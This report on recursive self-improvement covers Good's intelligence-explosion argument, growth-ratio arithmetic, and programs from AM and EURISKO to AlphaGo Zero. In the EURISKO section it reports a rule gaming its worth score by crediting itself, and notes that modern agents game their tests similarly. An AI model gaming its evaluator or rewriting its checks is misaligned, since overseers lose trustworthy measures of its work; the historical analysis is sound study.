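# Recursive self-improvement in AI: past examples, why the narrow cases stalled, and what would make it general

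## What recursive self-improvement means, and how a loop compounds or dies out

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which an AI system helps to produce a more able system, which then helps to produce the next one. The idea is nearly as old as the field of artificial intelligence and was theory for most of that time, but parts of the loop are now ordinary engineering. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that language models routinely revise their own outputs, train on data they generated and rewrite the code that surrounds them. It concludes that the open-ended form of the loop still runs into limits in every respect that current evidence can measure. The main questions are why past loops ran into limits and whether a future one would.

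### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often omit. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) had already argued that once a good enough machine existed, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could set it to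 design a better one, and an explosion would "clearly" occur.

Good's argument doesn't justify the words "unquestionably" and "clearly". It gives a reason to expect one machine better than the one people built, but not to expect the next step to be as large or as easy, because the design problem might get harder faster than the designers get better. Good came closest to filling this gap when he guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

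In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as a chain of systems, each of which creates the next. He called the missing step on which it depends the "proportionality thesis": more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This might be false, because intelligence might have an upper limit or a smarter system might be no better as a designer. Returns might also shrink, so that a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation and 2.5 percent in the one after. Even if this pattern continued forever, the total increase would be about 21 percent. Chalmers knew of no conclusive argument that rules these possibilities out, though he was more inclined to expect obstacles from outside the loop, such as a disaster or a decision to prevent the research.

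### Three kinds of improvement

People often confuse three things a program might do. Suppose a delivery firm uses a program to plan routes for its vans. Over the first few months, the program records how long each street takes to drive at each hour of the day, and its routes get faster as the records accumulate. The program is getting better at its task, but its code stays the same.

Next the firm adds a search routine. Every night the routine makes small changes to the formula that estimates driving times, tests each version on a thousand past days of deliveries, and keeps whichever would have saved the most driving. The program is now improving a component of itself, but the search routine stays the same. It makes the same sorts of changes on the three-hundredth night as on the first, and once it has found the good ones, little is left to find.

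Then a programmer applies the search routine to its own code. The routine tests changes to the way it generates changes, and keeps one if the altered version finds better formulas in an hour of computing than the old version did. The program is now improving its improvement process, which is whatever finds and makes the changes. In a real laboratory, that includes people and their tools as well as software. A gain in the improvement process can make later gains easier, as Good's argument requires.

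Good had already drawn this distinction in 1959. By his definition, an organisation learns if it uses experience to modify its procedure in a way that tends to improve the procedure. The method of modification is itself a procedure, "of type II", and improving that method is learning of type II. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, separates weak self-improvement from strong, recursive self-improvement in much the same way, and requires that a recursively self-improving system "gets better at getting better". Inventing a faster kind of memory would count as recursive, but buying more memory would not.

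A program that can improve itself may still stop improving. Yampolskiy's example is a program that optimises other programs for speed. If it is applied to its own source code, it might become 20 percent more efficient. A second round might add 3 percent, and after a few more there would be no further gain. These numbers are illustrative. The gains shrink because the faster optimiser uses the same techniques as the slower one, and its code already benefits from them.

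### Why the term causes confusion

METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of the most capable AI systems, sorted the current uses of "recursive self-improvement" in a short research note. All of them refer to feedback in which models' capabilities help make better models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the forum LessWrong use the term for any such feedback. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, reserve it for full autonomy, in which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without people.

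By the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement has been under way for years, but by Favaro and Clark's it hasn't started. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a definition this loose could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of quotations, quotes Clark distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI labs begins to compound.

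Autonomy and acceleration can also occur separately. A laboratory with no people in it could produce successors that improve by less each time and soon stop improving, while one with people at every stage could speed up for years. Good infers an explosion directly from the first machine that can do the designing. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this inference fails if ideas become harder to find or if a shortage of something else holds the loop back.

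People also disagree about what "self" means in the term. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen objects to applying it to automated AI research at all, because the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used it in 2008 for a single AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. A LessWrong post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls that the "hard" sense and uses "easy" for AIs that do research and build other, better AIs. The distinction probably matters a good deal for whether a successor keeps its predecessor's goals, but less for whether the gains compound. It is also blurry. Yampolskiy notes that a system that keeps rewriting itself may end up with almost none of its original code, and is then in effect building a different system to pursue the same ends.

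Because of this confusion, METR's researchers stopped using the term for technical purposes. They and their co-authors instead study "self-sustaining acceleration", which is progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, a much stricter meaning than Good's.

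From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly to mean a loop in which a system's abilities help produce a more capable system, which then repeats the step, with or without human involvement. This definition doesn't specify how far the improvement will go.

### The ratio between one gain and the next

How far self-improvement goes depends on how each gain compares with the one before. The route-planning program's first round of self-improvement might add 10 points to its score. If each later gain is half the last, the program adds 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the total gain never exceeds 20, however many rounds it runs. If each gain is 1.2 times the last, the program adds 12 points, then 14.4, then about 17.3, and the total gain passes 250 in the tenth round and grows without limit.

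In general, if the first gain is *g* and each later gain is *r* times the one before, the total after *n* rounds is *g*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*). When *r* is below 1, the total approaches *g*/(1 − *r*). When *r* is exactly 1, the formula doesn't apply, and the program keeps gaining 10 points every round. When *r* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

The ratio can change. Suppose the program must test every altered search routine for an hour, and the firm owns one computer. In the early rounds, better routines propose better changes and there is time to test them, so the limit hardly matters. By the sixth round, the routine proposes far more good changes than the computer can test, and the ratio falls from 1.2 to 0.5. The computer has become a bottleneck, an input that the loop needs but does not improve. The totals are then as follows.

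| Round | Total gain, ratio 0.5 | Total gain, ratio 1.2 | Total gain, ratio 1.2 until round 5, then 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 99.3 | 84.8 |
| 8 | 19.9 | 165 | 92.6 |
| Limit | 20 | none | about 95 |

For five rounds, the loop that stalls and the loop that runs away have identical scores, so an observer could tell them apart only by knowing about the computer. Using growth equations, Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that acceleration in real AI research now does not imply acceleration later. The possible bottlenecks they list include human labour, data, and the computing power needed for experiments, for training and for running the AI systems that do the research.

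A nuclear chain reaction depends on a ratio in the same way. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the example of the first human-made one, in Chicago in 1942, where the ratio was the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. As Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor in steps, the neutron level rose after each step and then stabilised. After one more pull the ratio stood at 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. The example shows that a small change in a ratio near 1 can have a large effect, but it is not evidence about what the ratio for AI would be.

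The ratio alone doesn't determine how fast the loop compounds. In the Chicago pile, a small share of the neutrons emerged with a delay, and the reaction depended on them to keep going. Yudkowsky notes that with the same ratio among only the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the equivalent of this delay is generation time, the time one full turn of the loop takes. At a ratio of 1.2, improvement compounds much faster if a turn takes a week than if each turn needs a new chip factory.

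A loop that dies out can still produce a large total gain. If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is 0.9 times the one before, the total approaches 100 points. With a ratio of 0.99, it approaches 1,000. Chalmers makes the related point that the gains need to keep pace only until systems are far beyond human ability.

The ratio also depends on the measuring scale, and Chalmers concedes that rescaling the measure of intelligence can make the argument fail. If a score rises from 100 to 120 to 144 to 172.8, the gains are 20, 24 and 28.8, each 1.2 times the last. On a logarithmic scale, the three gains are equal and the acceleration disappears. On a test with a maximum score of 100 percent, gains must shrink near the top whatever the system is doing. So a flattening curve is only weak evidence that a loop has died out, unless the scale tracks something people care about.

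### Four questions to ask of every case

A self-improving program needs an evaluator to decide which of two versions is better. The evaluator may be a game result, a test suite, a benchmark, a proof or a person. In 1959, Good asked how a machine could recognise that it had improved its own way of classifying things, and found that a criterion was hard to supply outside simple cases. A criterion for general ability is even harder to supply. Yampolskiy, for example, asks how one would compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker.

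Chen and colleagues sort their 1,250 papers by what the system improves and by who validates the improvement, and find that nearly all of them describe systems that improve against a fixed evaluator from outside. Their sorting leaves out what ended the improvement, which is what matters most in explaining why a loop stalled. Four questions cover the ground:

1. What did the system change? In the delivery firm's program, this was first a formula and later the search routine.
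2. What stayed fixed? Here it was the programming language, the single computer, the thousand past days and the rule that less driving is better. A bottleneck usually turns up somewhere on this list.
3. What served as the evaluator? Here it was a replay of those thousand days, which is cheap and hard to argue with.
4. Where did the gains stop, and did they stop because the system ran out of good changes or because the evaluator could no longer pick them out?

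The last question is often the hardest to answer. The search routine might have nothing left to try, or the routes for those thousand days might already be about as short as the roads allow, so further good ideas make no difference to the score. The score can also keep rising while next Monday's routes get no shorter, because the program is fitting its formula ever more closely to past traffic.

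## AM and EURISKO: programs that rewrote their own rules

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built two programs at Stanford University that searched for new ideas. AM used a fixed set of rules to invent mathematical concepts. Its successor, EURISKO, could also change the rules, so in principle it could improve its own improvement process. Both did well for a while and then stalled. They have become the standard examples of what *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) calls the "bootstrap fallacy", the supposed mistake of expecting a program to improve itself without limit.

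### How AM found numbers and primes

AM, short for Automated Mathematician, was the subject of Lenat's 1976 doctoral thesis. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Lenat gave it 115 concepts from set theory, such as the union of two sets, and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to look for examples of any new concept, and another was to create a more general version of any concept that had few examples.

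AM kept a list of tasks ranked by priority, called an agenda. It took the top task, gathered the rules that might help with it, and ran them. A rule could fill in facts about a concept, define a new concept or add tasks to the agenda. Other rules scored each new concept for how useful and interesting it was, and AM gave more attention to those that scored high. AM had no theorem to aim for, so these scoring rules, which Lenat had written, were its evaluator.

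AM stored the definition of each concept as a short test written in the programming language Lisp. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) gives the example of "set of sets", whose test checks that a thing is a set and that each of its elements is also a set. If AM replaced the word "set" with "list" in that test, it got a working definition of a list of lists. AM treated the new test as the definition of a sensible concept, and might later look for examples of it.

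Haase partly rebuilt both of Lenat's programs at MIT, and his *Discovery Systems* (1987) traces how AM got from sets to numbers. AM had a test for whether two lists were equal, and loosened it into a test for whether they were the same size. A rule called CANONIZE then produced a procedure that replaces every element of a list with the symbol T, which makes any two lists of the same size equal. Every list of three things, for example, becomes T, T, T. These rows of T's behave like the counting numbers, and Lenat named them "Numbers".

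From there AM could reuse the operations it already had. Union led to addition, and addition to multiplication. A rule that recommended studying the inverse of any interesting operation led AM from multiplication to divisors, and then to primes, the numbers with exactly two divisors. When AM restricted addition to primes, the sums in its examples were the even numbers, so it proposed a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

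Lenat later played down AM's discovery of arithmetic. AM had started with the concept of a "bag", a collection that can contain the same item more than once, which is already a natural way to represent numbers.

After about 200 discoveries, the share of AM's new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent, Johnson reports, and AM defined concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat first explained this by saying he had written the rules for sets, so AM had none suited to the number theory it had reached. He added some by hand, which raised the share of good concepts slightly.

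### How EURISKO changed a rule

Lenat's remedy was to let the program work on its rules the same way it worked on its concepts. EURISKO stored everything in one format, a "unit" with named slots. The unit for a weapon in a war game had slots for the weapon's type, damage and worth on a scale from 0 to 1000. The unit for a rule had slots for the rule's conditions, actions and record so far. A rule that could generalise a mathematical concept could therefore also generalise a rule, including itself.

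Lenat describes one such change, to a rule named H12:

1. H12 had run successfully many times. Another rule recommended generalising any operation with a record like that, and so the task of generalising H12 went onto the agenda.
2. When the task reached the top, a further rule found that H12's quick preliminary test joined its conditions with AND. It made a copy, H12′, with OR in place of AND, so that meeting any one condition was enough.
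3. EURISKO ran H12′ and kept statistics. The copy passed its preliminary test much more often than H12, but turned out to be truly relevant no more often, and the test was no quicker to run.
4. EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them prohibited replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions. Another prohibited generalising a preliminary test at all.
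5. Most of these prohibitions were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO obeyed each one only some of the time and recorded what happened. The one about AND and OR survived, along with a variant of the one about preliminary tests.

This is a real but small case of a program improving its improvement process. The surviving rules affected every later attempt to change a rule, but EURISKO gained only a way to avoid one kind of wasted effort.

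Deeper changes went badly. Lenat had also stored EURISKO's main control loop as units so that the program could rewrite it, but he reports that these rewrites always caused bugs. EURISKO was somewhat more successful with ordinary Lisp code. It found that the comparison function EQ was a faster but stricter version of EQUAL, and began substituting one for the other in its own code. Most of the substitutions were useless or introduced bugs, but a few were improvements.

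Rules could also game the worth scores. One of the first rules that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly rose almost to the maximum score, and Lenat could not see why at first. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. Such tricks were hard to stop because the rules could modify any code in the system, including any safeguard Lenat added. He finally put a small part of the code where no rule could alter it. Agents built on language models now game their tests in similar ways.

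Lenat's fix had a drawback in principle, because a program that can rewrite everything can also rewrite the measure of its success. He had to hold part of the improvement process fixed to keep the scores meaningful. Another rule that EURISKO wrote recommended deleting every machine-written rule. Fortunately, that rule was among the first deleted, since it was machine-written too.

### The fleet tournaments

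EURISKO's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in the Traveller series. Players designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, under rules that filled more than a hundred pages. Each ship had about 50 parameters, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. The battles took little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually won.

Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, and a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then changed a fleet, discarded illegal designs and simulated a battle between the new fleet and an older one. It compared the winner with the loser and proposed general design rules that would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against recorded battles and, if several remained, designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others. The rules that passed these tests restricted the next round of changes.

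EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about twenty agile ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the opponent lost five. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. The fleet won the 1981 national tournament, and Lenat says that nobody connected with the program had played the game before or seen it played.

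The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a very different fleet of fast ships that had no armour. One rule it had learned the year before, to choose values close to an extreme but not quite at it, still applied. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament, which would have been too late for EURISKO to design a fleet in the first year. According to Lenat, the organisers then threatened to discontinue the event if he entered and won a third time.

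The 1982 win is probably the best evidence that EURISKO's learning made its later learning faster. But this evidence rests on Lenat's account, and he knew much more about the game by then. Also, the rules that carried over were about fleets, not about how to find better rules.

Lenat gave himself the larger share of the credit for the first win, splitting it "about 60/40%". By the time he described the program, it had used about 1,300 hours of computing time. Every 12 hours or so, he went through the results, deleted rules that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. He thought neither he nor EURISKO could have won alone. The program came up with all the unusual designs, but a person helped evaluate its results throughout.

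The game also suited EURISKO unusually well. Many of the winning designs exploited loopholes. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, and the ship fought on as before. Lenat said that most of these findings did not apply to real navies. That did no harm here because the simulator followed the tournament's rulebook, so designs that exploited the simulator also won real matches, whereas in most fields the test only approximates the goal.

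### Results in other fields

Lenat also applied EURISKO to three-dimensional microchips, with the Stanford professor James Gibbons as the expert. It first combined basic materials and electric fields, and quickly reinvented well-known parts such as the silicon diode. Gibbons thought this level of detail was too low, and the team switched to working with the paths along which current flows. Rules that favoured symmetry soon produced a compact device that computes two logical functions, NAND and OR, at once. Roughly one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took about ten times as much computing as designing the fleets. EURISKO also produced a less practical memory cell, which Lenat, quoted by Johnson, said would work most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip.

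EURISKO's results in mathematics give a better idea of how often it improved its own rules. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts, and 200 of them proved interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new rules and seven were useful new kinds of slot. One rule was to look for a fast way to compute the inverse of an operation before using that inverse. EURISKO found none of the powerful new rules that Lenat had hoped for in set theory or number theory. He suggested that mathematicians had already exhausted the field, or that he had organised its concepts too rigidly.

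These totals don't show whether EURISKO's improvements compounded. To tell, we would need to know whether it found good rules faster after adding the eleven than before, and Lenat doesn't compare the two. The closest evidence comes from a simulation of biological evolution, in which EURISKO learned rules about which mutations go well together. For example, a change to thicker fur might come with whiter fur and smaller ears. The simulated animals hardly improved with random mutation but improved quickly with the learned rules. This is good evidence that learned rules can speed up a search, but it doesn't test whether they speed up the search for rules.

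### Why changing rules was harder than changing concepts

When Lenat first let AM's rules operate on each other, the results were repeatedly terrible. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown looked for the reason in how the programs represented their ideas.

AM explored mathematics indirectly, by making small changes to short pieces of Lisp, such as changing a word or combining two tests, and then examining the results. This worked because many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so a small change to one often produces another. As AM went on, its definitions grew to half a page, and the same changes rarely produced anything useful.

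From the beginning, the rules were hard to improve through random changes. Each had an IF part and a THEN part, and some of these parts ran to more than a page of code. A random change to that much interlocking code will usually break it, while a change to a two-line definition has a fair chance of producing something meaningful.

Over several years, Lenat's team broke the IF and THEN parts of the rules into many smaller slots, each with a specific purpose. For example, many rules ended by printing something, so the team created a slot for final printing and moved those commands there. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and small changes again produced a high proportion of good rules.

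AM had stalled for lack of new rules. EURISKO could find new rules, but its progress came to depend on new ways of writing them, which still came largely from people. As it entered new fields, it needed new kinds of slot, about one for every seven rules it found. It could create some itself, as when chip designs with hundreds of components overloaded the slot for "parts" and EURISKO split it into separate slots for gates, wires and so on. Lenat considered this one of the most important things the program could do in the long run, but it happened rarely.

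Haase offers a somewhat different explanation. He argues that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use its new concepts as input to the procedure that made them. CANONIZE took AM from sets to numbers but never worked again. It could recognise only a few kinds of similarity between lists, such as having the same elements in a different order, and the rows of T's it produced had no internal structure for it to work on. This would explain why AM made only one jump to a new subject.

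Nobody has properly tested either explanation. Lenat admitted that his own account was circular, because he had drawn its principles from the same successes and failures it was meant to explain. In a 1987 Usenet post, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure for AI because nobody had done the follow-up experiments that could show why it worked and why it stopped.

### The turn to Cyc

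In 1984 Lenat began work on Cyc, a large store of general knowledge that people would enter largely by hand, and his experience with EURISKO suggests why. Someone had to type in the basic concepts of each new field before EURISKO could work in it, and the program learned little where its knowledge was thin. For instance, it tried to build models of its users, but Lenat reports that it learned very little without a deep model of how people use computers.

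In the 1983 conference version of their paper, quoted in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), Lenat and Brown describe acquiring knowledge as the main bottleneck in building large AI programs, and finding a suitable representation as a serious part of the problem. The programmer White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (2023) that Lenat originally intended Cyc as a knowledge assistant for EURISKO. If so, Cyc was an attempt to give EURISKO knowledge that it needed to keep improving but could not produce itself.

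### What the recovered code can confirm

For four decades, outsiders had to rely mostly on Lenat's descriptions. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance, and that research of this kind gives others little to build on. Conflicting accounts of how AM found the primes illustrate the difficulty. Johnson attributes the discovery to a rule about looking for extreme examples, while Haase attributes it to a rule about partly overlapping concepts.

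In a draft reply, Lenat accepted much of the criticism and said he strongly agreed with its moral, though he wished the critics had picked someone else's program. He admitted that the thesis was sloppy in places. For example, the 243 rules it listed corresponded to only about 150 in the code, some of them very large. He maintained that the control structure worked as he had described and that the complexity was in the rules. He also agreed that the obscure passages were central to how AM worked, because they dealt with writing and testing tiny Lisp programs. This fits the explanation he later published with Brown.

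EURISKO was even harder to check, because Lenat did not release the code. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong post, says its author knew of nobody who had confirmed the program's results. The post also quotes Yudkowsky's description of EURISKO as perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built.

The code turned up in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. White_Flame noticed that the AM thesis named the program's files, searched for them, and found Lenat's old directories in SAILDART, an archive from Stanford's AI laboratory. A password had protected them during his lifetime. Another programmer, seveno4, published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on a modern revival of Lenat's Lisp system, and White_Flame reports that it needed almost no changes. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame warns that one AM file is much newer than the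 rest and that an older version might be necessary.

Since the recovery, anyone can read EURISKO's rules and main loop and confirm that it was a real, working program. The recovery does not confirm the tournament designs, the circuits or the rate at which EURISKO found good rules. In the published instructions for starting the program, seveno4 does not mention trying to repeat those results. Even a faithful rerun might not match them, because it would lack Lenat's decisions each morning about which rules to keep.

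## Game-playing programs that learned by playing themselves

Lenat had to check EURISKO's results every 12 hours or so, because nothing else could reliably separate its good rules from its bad ones. Board games don't have this problem, since the rules determine who won. A program can play against itself, learn from the results and keep improving without anyone checking its work. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but none of them became better at designing game-playing programs.

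### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built an early checkers program that learned by playing itself. He wrote it in his spare time and described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959). The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. Each score was a weighted sum of terms, each measuring one feature of the position, such as control of the centre. Samuel supplied 38 terms, and the program used 16 at a time and kept the rest in reserve.

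The program learned by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared its earlier score for a position with a newer score that came from looking further ahead. If the two differed, it treated the newer score as more accurate and adjusted its weights to match. About once every eight moves, it also swapped its least useful term for one from the reserve. Beta's formula stayed the same throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case the learning had got stuck. After 28 games, the program was a "better-than-average player".

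Samuel never let the program change the term that counted each side's pieces, because that term defined the task. If its sign had been reversed, the program would have tried to lose its pieces, and learning would have made it better at losing. Without any fixed term, the program could have made its scores agree perfectly by measuring something irrelevant, such as the number of squares on the board. Lenat later had to protect part of EURISKO's code for much the same reason.

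The program's learning soon reached a plateau. Samuel blamed the list of terms, which people had written, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967). The program could drop a term or bring one back, but it couldn't invent one. In 1959 Samuel had found no satisfactory way to make it invent terms, and eight years later he thought that goal was just as distant.

Samuel raised the plateau himself by changing the form of the evaluation. He replaced the weighted sum with tables that recorded which combinations of features went with good moves, and trained both versions on moves from expert games. He scored each version's agreement with the experts on a scale where 1 means always rating the expert's move above every alternative. The weighted sum stopped improving at 0.26 after about 50,000 moves, while the tables, using the same 27 features, reached 0.48 after about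 175,000. So both the list of features and the form of the evaluation had limited the program, and it could not have removed either limit itself.

The program also depended on Samuel for its search techniques. It skipped lines of play that could not affect the choice of move, which in an ideal case cut a search ten moves deep from over 1,000 hours to about five minutes. Samuel said it would be nice to have the computer learn to improve such techniques, but he knew of no practical way. The program still fell short of the best players. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his mail games against it and drew one hurried game over the board.

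### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, avoided the problem of missing terms in his backgammon program, which he described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995). The program used a neural network to estimate each side's chances from a description of the board. Training adjusted how the network's inner layers combined the inputs. These combinations replaced Samuel's terms, and nobody had to think of them in advance.

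The "TD" in the name stands for temporal difference, the difference between successive predictions. Suppose the network gives White a 60 percent chance of winning, and one move later gives White 70 percent. Nobody yet knows who will win, but the later estimate is probably better because it is closer to the end of the game. Training therefore moves the earlier estimate towards 70 percent. On the last move, the actual result takes the place of the later estimate. Over many games, accurate predictions spread backwards from the end of the game to the opening. The change to the network's weights *w* after move *t* is

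Δ*w* = α(*V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇*V*ₖ

where *V*ₜ is the prediction at move *t* and the sum runs over all moves up to *t*. The gradient ∇*V*ₖ gives the effect of each weight on the prediction at move *k*, and α sets the size of the change. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far back in the game the correction reaches.

Version 2.1 of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, trained on 1.5 million games against itself. It then lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games. People still contributed a good deal, since Tesauro had by then given the program a short look-ahead and added hand-designed features to the network's input.

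Backgammon probably suited self-play unusually well. The dice force the program into many different positions, while in a game without dice it can keep playing much the same game. In Go, early self-play programs reached only a weak amateur level.

### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

In March 2016, the AI company DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. That version had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes it.

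AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in the current position and the few before it. It produces a probability for each possible move, *p*, and a prediction of the winner, *v*, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The search then uses these outputs to explore the moves that might follow. It runs 1,600 simulations for each move it plays. At every step of a simulation, it picks the move with the highest value of

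*Q* + *cP*√(Σ*N*)/(1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average of the network's predictions for the positions reached through that move so far. *P* is the probability the network gave the move, *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it, and Σ*N* is the total for all available moves. The constant *c* controls how much the search explores. The search mostly follows the network's suggestions at first, then turns to the moves that have led to good positions as evidence accumulates. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than *p* does.

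The training loop has four steps:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, searching for about 0.4 seconds before each move. Some added randomness keeps the games varied.
2. The program stores each position with the search's probabilities, π, and the eventual winner, *z*.
3. Training adjusts the network so that *p* moves closer to π and *v* moves closer to *z*.
4. After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55 percent, it becomes the new best network and generates the next games.

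The third step minimises the loss function

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − πᵀ log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first part penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and the search's. The last discourages large values of the network's weights, θ, so that the network doesn't fit its training games too closely. The constant *c* in this part is different from the one in the search.

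If the network gives a move a 10 percent chance and the search raises this to 60 percent, training moves the network's figure towards 60. When a similar position next arises, the search starts from this better guess and can use its 1,600 simulations to look further along the promising lines. The search then improves on the new guess, and the network is trained on that result in turn.

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it beat that version 100 games to 0. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of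 games.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days, network alone | 3,055 |

The search was therefore worth 2,130 points. Without it, the final network was slightly weaker than the first published AlphaGo, which did search.

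Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. This network was stronger at first and stayed better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), took the results as evidence that programs can do much better by learning from experience than by relying on human expertise.

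### How the gains slowed

At 25,000 games a round, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run comes to about 200 rounds, or one every 22 minutes. In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis explain that each round improved the program slightly, which made the next round's games better and the network more accurate.

Play improved smoothly and quickly at first, then much more slowly. The first run went from random play to the level of AlphaGo Lee, about 3,700 points, in a day and a half. The second run finished only about 1,450 points above that level after 40 days, even with a larger network. The comparison is rough because the runs used different networks and the matches allowed different thinking times, but the slowdown is clear.

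The curve may have flattened for several reasons. The network learns about moves from the difference between its own choices and the search's, and that difference probably shrinks as the network improves. A network of fixed size can also store only so much, and perfect play sets an upper limit that nobody knows. The training schedule may explain some of the flattening too. In the first run, Silver and colleagues cut the size of each adjustment to the network tenfold after 400,000 training steps and tenfold again after 600,000. So the shape of the curve doesn't establish that more self-play could not have improved the network.

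### What the loop left unchanged

Self-play changed only the network's weights. The rules of Go, the search procedure, the network's design, the training method and the hardware stayed the same during a run.

Some of these fixed parts mattered a great deal. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games to compare AlphaGo Zero's design with AlphaGo Lee's. People had made two improvements to the design. Switching to a residual network, a design from image recognition in which information can skip past layers, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate networks for choosing moves and predicting the winner added around 600 more.

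Self-play could not have produced a new kind of layer or a faster search, however long it ran, because the network outputs only 362 move probabilities and a prediction of the winner. Training can improve those numbers, but they cannot describe a change to the program's design. EURISKO could at least represent its own rules and try changes to them. Similarly, Lee Sedol was a far better Go player than DeepMind's engineers, but this would not have helped him design AlphaGo.

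The network is part of its own improvement process because it guides the search that produces its training data. This explains why self-play could get so far beyond its starting point. A fixed teacher would have limited how good the network could become, but here the search improved as the network did. The method for turning games into better weights, however, did not change during training. To compound in the way Good imagined, the program would also have needed to find better methods.

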